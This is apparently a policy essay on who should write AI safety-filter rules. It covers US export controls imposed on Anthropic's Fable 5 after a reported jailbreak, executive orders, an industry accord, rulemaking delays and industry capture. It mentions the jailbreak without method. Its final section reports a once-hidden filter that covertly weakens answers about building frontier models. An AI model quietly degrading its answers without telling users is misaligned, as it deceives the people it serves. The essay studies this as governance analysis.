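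David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a different explanation. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

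Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the problem seriously. An official also said the controls covered only Anthropic because other companies' models had not passed the capability level that Mythos had reached.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter recorded commitments by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.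 Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

These explanations would give another developer little guidance. Its engineers could infer that a filter on a model as capable as Mythos should resist jailbreaks and that the company should respond quickly when officials call, but not how many failures the government would tolerate or which requests it most wanted blocked. Even so, Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls gives Anthropic a strong reason to satisfy officials about every later filter.

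### A private letter in place of a rule

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

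It lacked almost every safeguard that comes with an ordinary rule:

| | Ordinary rule | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The agency publishes its proposal | Commerce wrote privately to Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
| Evidence | Courts expect the agency to disclose its technical studies | Anthropic says it received no specific details |
| Comments | Anyone can comment, and the agency answers significant points | None |
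| Start | Normally at least 30 days after publication | Immediately |
| Scope | Every company that fits the rule's description | One company and two models |
| Court review | Judges can strike down an arbitrary rule | No review under the APA |

Most of these omissions were possible because the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the APA's procedures. But a section of the export control statute that Lutnick cited requires the government to include notice and comment in its process for identifying emerging technologies. The Commerce Secretary can then control those technologies, including through interim controls on a single person or company.

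Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and what criteria Anthropic had to meet to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An agency making an ordinary rule would have had to address most of these points in public.

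#### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's other legal basis was a regulation on exports to military intelligence users in listed countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual reason to worry about such users. But it found no precedent for using that regulation to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

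Anthropic also probably isn't exporting anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5, because the model stays on the company's servers and the user receives only its answers. Mayer Brown points out that the department's advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

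Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could argue that access to Fable amounts to such a release, because a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay finds the argument weak because the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

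The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he considers the legal framework plausible at first sight, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of the model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That theory would support controlling dangerous answers more readily than banning all access. A government relying on it would have to consider whether the filter worked, because there would be little left to control if the filter reliably stopped the dangerous answers.

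Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question. The withdrawal removed most of the immediate harm the company was suing over.

### Speed and published criteria

The best argument for the letter is that a rule would have taken too long. If the bypass had worked on power grids or banks, attackers could have done enormous damage before a 60-day comment period ended. Officials had a warning from a company with expert staff and no obvious reason to hurt its own investment. They couldn't publish all their evidence without telling attackers how to get past the filter. Senior officials also said they used export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The controls were easy to reverse, and the models came back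 within three weeks.

But the letter was a crude way to fix a filter. It cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, including vetted defenders', although the report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The letter may have focused on foreigners because it relied on export control law, which IAPP says was probably "the only legal tool immediately available".

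Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* makes the broader objection that if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier models, because every filter in use has such weaknesses. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound if the government did apply that standard. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

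Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from the case. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such directives could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that finds a flaw in its own filter may hesitate to report it if doing so could get its main product shut down the same evening.

The government could have acted quickly and still published criteria. For example, it could announce in advance that it will suspend a model if a jailbreak gives users dangerous capabilities that no widely available model offers, and that CAISI will check this within a few days. That would not reveal how any particular jailbreak works. With that criterion in place, the June dispute would have been mostly about whether the bypass let Fable 5 do more than GPT-5.5 could, which testers could check. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for jailbreak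 severity that starts from the same question.

Officials could also have published more afterwards. Just Security suggested public guidance on the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions. Mayer Brown suggested the department work out which technical features concerned it and publish a control covering every model that has them. A real emergency is a good reason to act before asking for comments, but that reason had largely gone by 30 June, when the department said it was satisfied. It still didn't tell other developers what had satisfied it.

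Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a longtime supporter of AI oversight, criticises the administration for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" ten days after announcing a voluntary framework.

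### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had created that framework on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, by signing Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how it works. Security agencies develop classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The government then invites companies to let it examine those models for up to 30 days before the companies give them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

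The order does not require filters. Its tests measure what a model can do, and the review is voluntary. But reviewers with early access can try to break a model's filters and tell the company what they find. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers its models and safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and share new safeguards for testing after serious jailbreaks.

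Officials have treated the voluntary process as nearly mandatory. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Another official said that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

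OpenAI also limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and released the model more widely in July. According to Axios, the company said such reviews were not sustainable. Thomas and colleagues reported criticism that the government's choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque. They also quoted Isaac Harris of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, who took the end of the controls as a sign that there was now a process for setting standards for US models.

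If there is a process, outsiders know little about it. The framework was due by 1 August. A week later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of its details remained confidential. The administration still had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and who had access to it. Classifying the test questions is easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify keeping secret the definition of a covered model or the standard for passing a review.

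### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors.

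The companies agreed to deadlines only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
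| End of January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

These commitments include nothing specific about filters. A filter would presumably count as a technical safety control, but each company sets its own minimum standards. Anthropic could probably meet the January deadline with its existing filter policies, and a company with much weaker filters could set a lower minimum.

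The auditors could still usefully check whether a filter works as the company's policy describes, for instance by measuring how many harmful requests it misses, and report the results to the board. Directors would learn more from that than from a count of blocked requests. But the companies only have to hire the auditors by the end of December, and Stan notes that no date has been set for them to finish their work. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored a bad audit would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty under the accord.

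### Pressure through military contracts

The government can also influence an AI company as a customer. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted contract terms that let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped contractors from using its AI in their work for the US military. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

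The dispute was mainly about Anthropic's usage policy, but it matters for filters because a company can use them to enforce the same limits automatically. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the Pentagon as demanding a version of the model without guardrails against those uses. A supplier that accepted "all lawful purposes" would have little room to keep a filter that blocked lawful military requests. The terms would not require it to change its filters for ordinary customers.

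Any buyer may insist on a product that suits its needs, and the armed forces can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations they carry out. But the designation also restricted what other companies could use, which goes further than taking business elsewhere. A developer with many military contractors as customers would have to weigh losing them before adopting a limit that the Pentagon disliked. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious and thinks the June export controls had a stronger legal basis.

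A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June sets broader conditions for AI used in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operate within the law and government policy. The memorandum could affect which models agencies buy, but it doesn't specify which requests a filter should block.

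The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, and four months later the Commerce Department objected that the company's restrictions were too easy to get around. The two demands are compatible, since the government could want loose limits for its own forces and strict ones for everyone else. But the earlier dispute made people suspicious of the later one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, while Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the controls were an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme concern for national security. If Commerce had published its criteria, he could have checked whether they would apply to any company with the same model and the same flaw.

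## Which process can keep up with new models?

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between 9 June and 9 November 2026, or about one every 11 weeks. Average times for agency rules and technical standards range from about one year to nearly eight. The averages are hard to compare, partly because researchers use different start and end points.

### How long rules and standards take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO normally measured the time from OSHA's first announcement that it was working on a standard to the publication of the final rule. The average was 93 months, or about 7.8 years, and the range was 15 months to 19 years. The median of the times GAO lists is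 also about 7.8 years, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average. On average, 39 months passed between the published proposal and the final rule, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a draft.

These figures leave out standards that OSHA had not finished by the end of 2010. For example, OSHA started work on a silica dust standard in 1997 and was still working on it in 2012.

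OSHA is slower than most agencies because courts require it to show that a standard is feasible in each industry it affects, and because its staff often depend on employers to let them visit. An agency writing a filter rule would have only a handful of frontier developers to study.

Figures for other agencies vary widely. In 2009, GAO found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Congressman Edolphus Towns (2009) noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged about one year in that study and the Food and Drug Administration seven. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study in which the advocacy group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took about 2.5 years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* adds that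 such rules took 41% longer than average, which implies about 1.8 years for rules in general.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives the most optimistic figure, a median of 13 months, and argues that long delays are specific to certain agencies. A few "instantaneous" rules help keep that median low.

Standards bodies are no faster. In a European Parliament debate in March 2026, participants said a European standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC replied in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) that the average for harmonised standards was 6.1 years, but conceded that this was still too long. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, the European Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare its request, drafting takes 3.1 to 4.4 years, and getting the finished standard cited in the EU's Official Journal takes 1.2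 years.

Standards that are not harmonised take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. CEN-CENELEC attributes the difference to the extra checks for harmonised standards. That is plausible, but people may also argue harder over a standard that gives companies legal protection.

ISO has used targets of 18, 24, 36 and 48 months from members' approval of a proposal to publication. Standards Norway's training material *Opplæringstrinn II* gives nine months as the shortest path, for a draft mature enough to go straight to the enquiry. Actual times can be longer than the targets. For standards published in 2002, ISO measured an average of 3.6 years and acknowledged that some projects had run out of time, been cancelled and then returned at a later stage. If ISO restarted the count for those projects, the true average was higher.

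Companies rarely disclose when they begin a revision, so outsiders have to measure its length from a public event. Anthropic announced its rewritten biology filter 59 days after Fable 5's launch, although its staff may have started drafting earlier. Anthropic's July rule on vulnerability searches lasted less than two months.

The last column of this table shows how many new versions of Fable would appear during each process if Anthropic kept releasing one every 11 weeks.

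| Process | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | New Fable versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules in general | Proposal | Completion | 13 months (median) | 5 |
| US rules with large economic effects | First listing in the regulatory agenda | Final rule | 2.5 years (average) | 12 |
| OSHA standards | First public sign of work | Final rule | 7.75 years (average) | 37 |
| European standards, not harmonised | Start of drafting | End of drafting | 2.6 to 2.7 years (average) | 12 or 13 |
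| ISO standards published in 2002 | Approval of the proposal | Publication | 3.6 years (average) | 17 |
| Harmonised European standards | Commission starts preparing its request | Citation in the Official Journal | 6.1 years (average) | 29 |
| Anthropic's biology filter | Launch of Fable 5 | Announcement of the new filter | 59 days | 0 |

Three releases are too few for a reliable forecast, and many new versions won't change what a filter should block. But even if only one in four did, a rule that took 2.5 years to finalize would become outdated three times before it was done. The count also covers just one company, while a general rule would have to suit every frontier developer's models.

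### The EU's missing standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on harmonised standards to fill in the details. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That allowed 23 months for work that normally takes three to four years.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for the AI Act standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they also missed a second deadline, in August 2025, but the drafting committee's own timeline, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives that deadline as August 2026. By April 2025, Euronews (2025) was reporting that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

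In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, it would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026.

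The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. The amendment cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request, and the others were still unfinished.

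Even the full set of standards would not specify what Anthropic's filters for Fable should block. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects they cover. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of those models to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't carry the same presumption of legal compliance as following the standards.

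#### Why they were late

The drafting committee gave three reasons: the subject was new and technically complex, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never written a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, cites the scale of the task and heated disputes about working methods and who could take part.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives broader reasons for the delay. Standards bodies are often underfunded for this work. Few people understand both engineers' concerns (how systems fail and how to test them) and lawyers' concerns (responsibility and the right to challenge a decision). Companies that take part also have an incentive to keep the requirements loose. The article gives no example of a company doing this in the European committee, and normal drafting time alone accounts for most of the delay.

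Just Security argues that companies write the standard themselves when no official one exists. Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier will write down what it considers acceptable, and a court may later rely on that document because it has nothing else to compare the system with. Similarly, if a law required "adequate" safeguards and nobody had defined the term, a developer's own target for attacks missed by its filters could become the legal standard.

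A court could still reject the company's interpretation, as Just Security accepts. For high-risk systems in the EU, the postponement has made the problem less immediate because companies don't yet have to show compliance, but people affected by those systems have to wait at least 16 months longer for the law's protection.

### First rules, corrections and emergencies

A company can write a first filter policy before anyone needs it, because it can delay the model's release until the filter is ready. Agencies and standards bodies usually start work after a product is on sale. But OSHA once adopted a large set of rules quickly, because the 1970 law that created it let it adopt existing consensus standards without asking for comments during its first two years. About 200 of those standards still underlie its rules.

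Correcting those rules has been much harder. By 2012, OSHA had left the vast majority of the adopted standards unchanged, despite decades of new machinery and technology. The law did not require it to update them. A filter rule copied from Anthropic's policy in July 2026 would have needed correcting by September, but it too could have stayed unchanged.

Agencies can make some corrections quickly. OSHA issued its first standard on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, four years before it proposed a change in 1988. It finalised that change 76 days after the proposal, but had signalled it 18 months before the proposal. Companies also correct some problems faster than others. Anthropic let ordinary users ask basic biology questions within two months, while professional biologists waited until about November for a programme they could apply to.

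In an emergency, the US government can act faster than any of these figures suggest. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 the day after Amazon's warning and lifted the controls 18 days later. A standards body could have published advice, but it can't force a company to withdraw a model.

OSHA has emergency powers too, but it issued no emergency standard between 1983 and 2012 because it found the required evidence so hard to assemble. It issued two in 2021, during the Covid pandemic, and the Supreme Court blocked the broader one. An emergency power over filters would be little use if the agency using it had to gather as much evidence as for a permanent rule.

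### What speed costs

Frequent policy changes are tiring for the people who work under them. Suppose a small firm built a code-checking tool on Fable 5 in June 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic had added a classifier, relaxed its rule on vulnerability searches and reorganised its exemptions. Most of these changes would have helped the firm, but it would have had to retest its product after each one. A slower policy author would have given the firm a worse rule, but one it could plan around.

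Working quickly also leaves less time for testing, which is more dangerous when a company loosens a filter than when it tightens one. Customers complain the same day if a filter is too strict, but the first sign that it is too loose may be a successful attack on somebody else. A company can therefore tighten a filter quickly and fix the false positives afterwards, but it should test a looser one against disguised harmful requests before release.

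Public bodies also make hasty mistakes. The fastest of the 58 OSHA standards, a 1989 update of exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, took 15 months. A court threw out the whole update because OSHA had not justified the limit for each chemical. An agency that set one error rate for every kind of cyberattack could face a similar objection. Taking longer doesn't guarantee that a rule will survive, either. OSHA spent more than eight years on an ergonomics rule that Congress overturned within months.

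Delay can lead to deaths. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, federal accident investigators recommended a rule on combustible dust after a series of fatal explosions. Two years later, OSHA was still working on the rule when sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. Nobody can be sure that a rule would have prevented the explosion, but the case suggests that a slow process can do more harm than a flawed rule.

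### Ways to speed up a slow process

One remedy is to put a stable goal in the main rule and the details in a technical annex that officials can update more often. The rule might set the share of harmful requests that a filter may miss, and the annex might specify the test questions and the models to use for comparison. In the United States, a binding annex would normally need public notice and comment too, so Congress would have to authorise a shorter procedure for it.

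The AI Act shows how this arrangement can fail. It sets broad goals, but the standards that were supposed to supply the details arrived late. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. A filter law would be safer if it required the agency to publish its own basic annex before the duties began, and allowed the agency to replace it when a better one was ready.

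Interim rules, such as the November chip rule, avoid the wait. But the agency already has the rule it wanted before it reads the comments. GAO found that agencies often asked for comments on major rules they had issued without a proposal, but did not always respond to the comments they received. Congress could make an interim filter rule lapse after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version.

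Standards bodies can save time by starting with a better draft. ISO gave this as a main reason for its shorter development times in 2002. A committee on cybersecurity filters could start with categories that a company had already tested. But a good draft removes only part of the delay. In October 2025, the European quality management standard was within weeks of its public enquiry, and it still took about another year to be published. The EU's decision to leave comments for the next version saves more time, at the risk of publishing mistakes that somebody has already pointed out.

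Legislators can also set deadlines. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 for the rest. Some of the time was saved because Congress let OSHA skip procedural steps for at least three of the nine. Even 55 months is still long enough for about 22 new versions of Fable. The European bodies also missed their deadlines.

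Automatic expiry prevents a rule from staying in force for decades through neglect. ISO and IEC's provisional specifications expire after six years, which is far too long for a list of what AI models can do. With a shorter limit, however, an agency that falls behind must either let a protection lapse or renew it without a proper review. Compulsory reviews are a milder alternative. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that the legal duty to review air quality standards regularly had helped them set those standards.

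Parts of a single filter policy could also have different expiry dates. A ban on writing ransomware could probably stay in force for years, while a list of what weaker models can already do might expire every three months, with an extension of a few weeks if its replacement was late.

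## Who gains undue influence over each process?

Companies take part in all three ways of writing a filter policy, and much of what they contribute is useful. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades an agency to adopt a good rule, or when an agency adopts a bad rule that no company lobbied for.

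### How capture works

Companies usually have much more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public does. Suppose that a weak filter rule saves each of five developers $50 million a year and costs each of 100 million people $5 in expected harm from cyberattacks. The public loses $500 million, twice what the developers gain. But each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will read a draft regulation to avoid losing $5.

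Companies also control much of the information. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. A developer can benefit without lying by choosing which test results to share and when.

Rule-makers may also depend on the industry for staff and money. An agency may hire engineers from AI companies, some of whom will hope to go back. Standards committees rely on experts whose employers pay for their time, and private verifiers paid by the firms they check would face similar pressure. Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without any lobbying. If everyone writing a policy thinks of misuse as malware and break-ins, they may not ask why the filter ignores fraud.

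In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules, or none. A filter rule could have either problem. Requiring expensive tests would burden start-ups, while allowing a high error rate would suit every company that sells a model.

Groups other than AI companies also have an interest in these policies. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could try to sway a central regulator. For example, a filter that stopped chatbots from giving legal advice would protect lawyers from competition, even if it didn't protect people from bad advice.

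### What evidence would show capture?

A rule that matches what companies asked for doesn't prove capture, because companies are sometimes right. Suppose Anthropic persuades the Commerce Department to allow more vulnerability searches by arguing that weaker models can already do them. If independent testers get the same result, the department probably just relied on good expertise. Capture is more likely if the department never checked the claim, ignored equally good evidence from critics, or kept the rule after later tests contradicted it.

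An investigator would therefore want the drafts from before and after each meeting with industry, and the evidence behind each change. They would also need an account of what the public interest required, and people disagree about that. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. A permissive filter rule may seem sensible to someone who cares a lot about wrongful blocks, but look like capture by industry to someone who cares more about missed attacks.

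Most studies of rule-making measure who takes part and whose requests succeed. They can show that industry has more influence than other groups, but rarely that the resulting rules were worse for the public.

### Influence on agency rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with the final rules. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The comparison doesn't rule out that businesses simply sent better evidence.

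Companies have even more of an advantage before the formal process begins than they do in the comments. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Law students coded each contact in the agency's records by date, type and who made it. The EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before it proposed each rule. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule and exchanged another 86 written messages with the agency over formal information requests. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

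The informal contacts alone favor industry over public interest groups by 120 to one. The article puts the ratio at 170 or more, which doesn't follow from its own averages, but the imbalance is enormous either way. An EPA official gave the reasonable excuse that without early help from industry, the agency would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

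The imbalance continued once the public could comment. The law review site Jotwell reports that industry filed 81% of the comments on these rules and public interest groups 4%, and that 83% of the changes between the proposed and final versions weakened the rule. The coders counted small and large changes equally, and assumed that industry caused the weakening changes. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected pressure to relax them. Still, Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly for its reputation for resisting capture, so the imbalance is probably due more to the process than to officials who were unusually easy to influence.

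The imbalance before the proposal would probably be even larger for a filter rule, since a handful of companies have most of the data. The department's first draft might well use categories that Anthropic or OpenAI had written. Critics could then dispute the boundaries between categories, but would find it much harder to get the department to replace them.

Lobbyists can also try to change federal rules during White House review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This association doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, because businesses may lobby on rules that officials are already inclined to change.

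Companies can also sue over a final rule and then negotiate a settlement in private. Wagner and colleagues describe an EPA rule on wood preservatives that drew comments from 267 people and groups, only three of whom went to court. Two environmental groups had won changes during the comment period but did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undid some of those changes.

### Fake comments

Industry can also create the appearance of public support. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) investigated public comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Investigators examined the comments, emails, bank records and invoices, and found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

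Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but most of the firms made up the responses, often using real people's names without permission. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student also used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

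The commission repealed the rule, but that doesn't show that the fake comments worked. Agencies have to answer arguments but don't have to count votes, and studies have found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. The more practical danger is that fake comments make the real ones harder to find. Language models make this worse. Researchers and agencies often identify mass campaigns by looking for identical or nearly identical text, and a well-written AI campaign would avoid detection by wording every comment differently.

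### Comments on AI policy

The best recent evidence on comments about AI is less alarming. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short submissions and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that comments alone let industry capture regulators through an advantage in information.

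Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents about twice as often. Companies may be leaving the more heavily sourced arguments to the associations that represent them. If so, the figures for businesses understate how often industry as a whole cites such sources.

Counting citations also misses the evidence that matters most for filters. An agency choosing an error rate would badly want a developer's unpublished test results, but a developer describing those results would have nothing to cite. The study also covers only what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues mention another study, of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

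### Influence on standards committees

Companies can gain influence over international standards through early information and coordination, as well as through money. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about standards from ISO and IEC. European companies tended to do better because their national standards bodies told them about new projects early and helped them agree on a position. American companies had many competing standards organisations and often got involved too late.

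By this account, helping to write the first draft of a filter standard gives a company more influence than sending a larger team to the final meeting. American AI companies may be at less of a disadvantage than the manufacturers in the survey, because they have offices around the world and can nominate employees through several national bodies.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, counted the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Its *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. Large American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, had several representatives between them.

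Defenders of the committee can reply that national delegations, not individual experts, cast the votes, and that people who build AI systems know how to test them. The EU also helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. A count of seats doesn't show what anyone argued for or whether they succeeded. But most of the work on a standard is drafting, which the experts do long before anyone votes, so it is fair to worry about who they are.

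#### Two companies that misused a standard

Two US Supreme Court cases describe in detail how companies used a standards process against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society's safety code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and Hydrolevel had started selling a rival version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code.

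McDonnell & Miller's executives met the committee's chairman and planned a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. The chairman wrote the society's reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe, and the company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had used its authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme. The executives got what they wanted through an interpretation of the code, without changing its text. A filter standard would also need a lot of interpretation, for example on whether a new tool counts as an "exploit".

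*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many US governments adopt as law. An expert panel had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in more buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting just to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The maker of the plastic conduit appealed, but the association's board decided that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

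The Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could not escape antitrust liability by claiming they were only trying to influence government. Both rulings give companies and standards bodies good reason to act fairly, but they mainly help competitors who lose sales. If every AI developer agreed on a weak filter standard, there might be no injured competitor to sue, and anyone harmed by a later cyberattack would have a much harder case.

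### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

A company that writes its own filter policy may write it to serve its own interests. The clearest suspected case is Fable 5's once-hidden filter on requests about building frontier language models.

According to the original system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic could make the answers less effective by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

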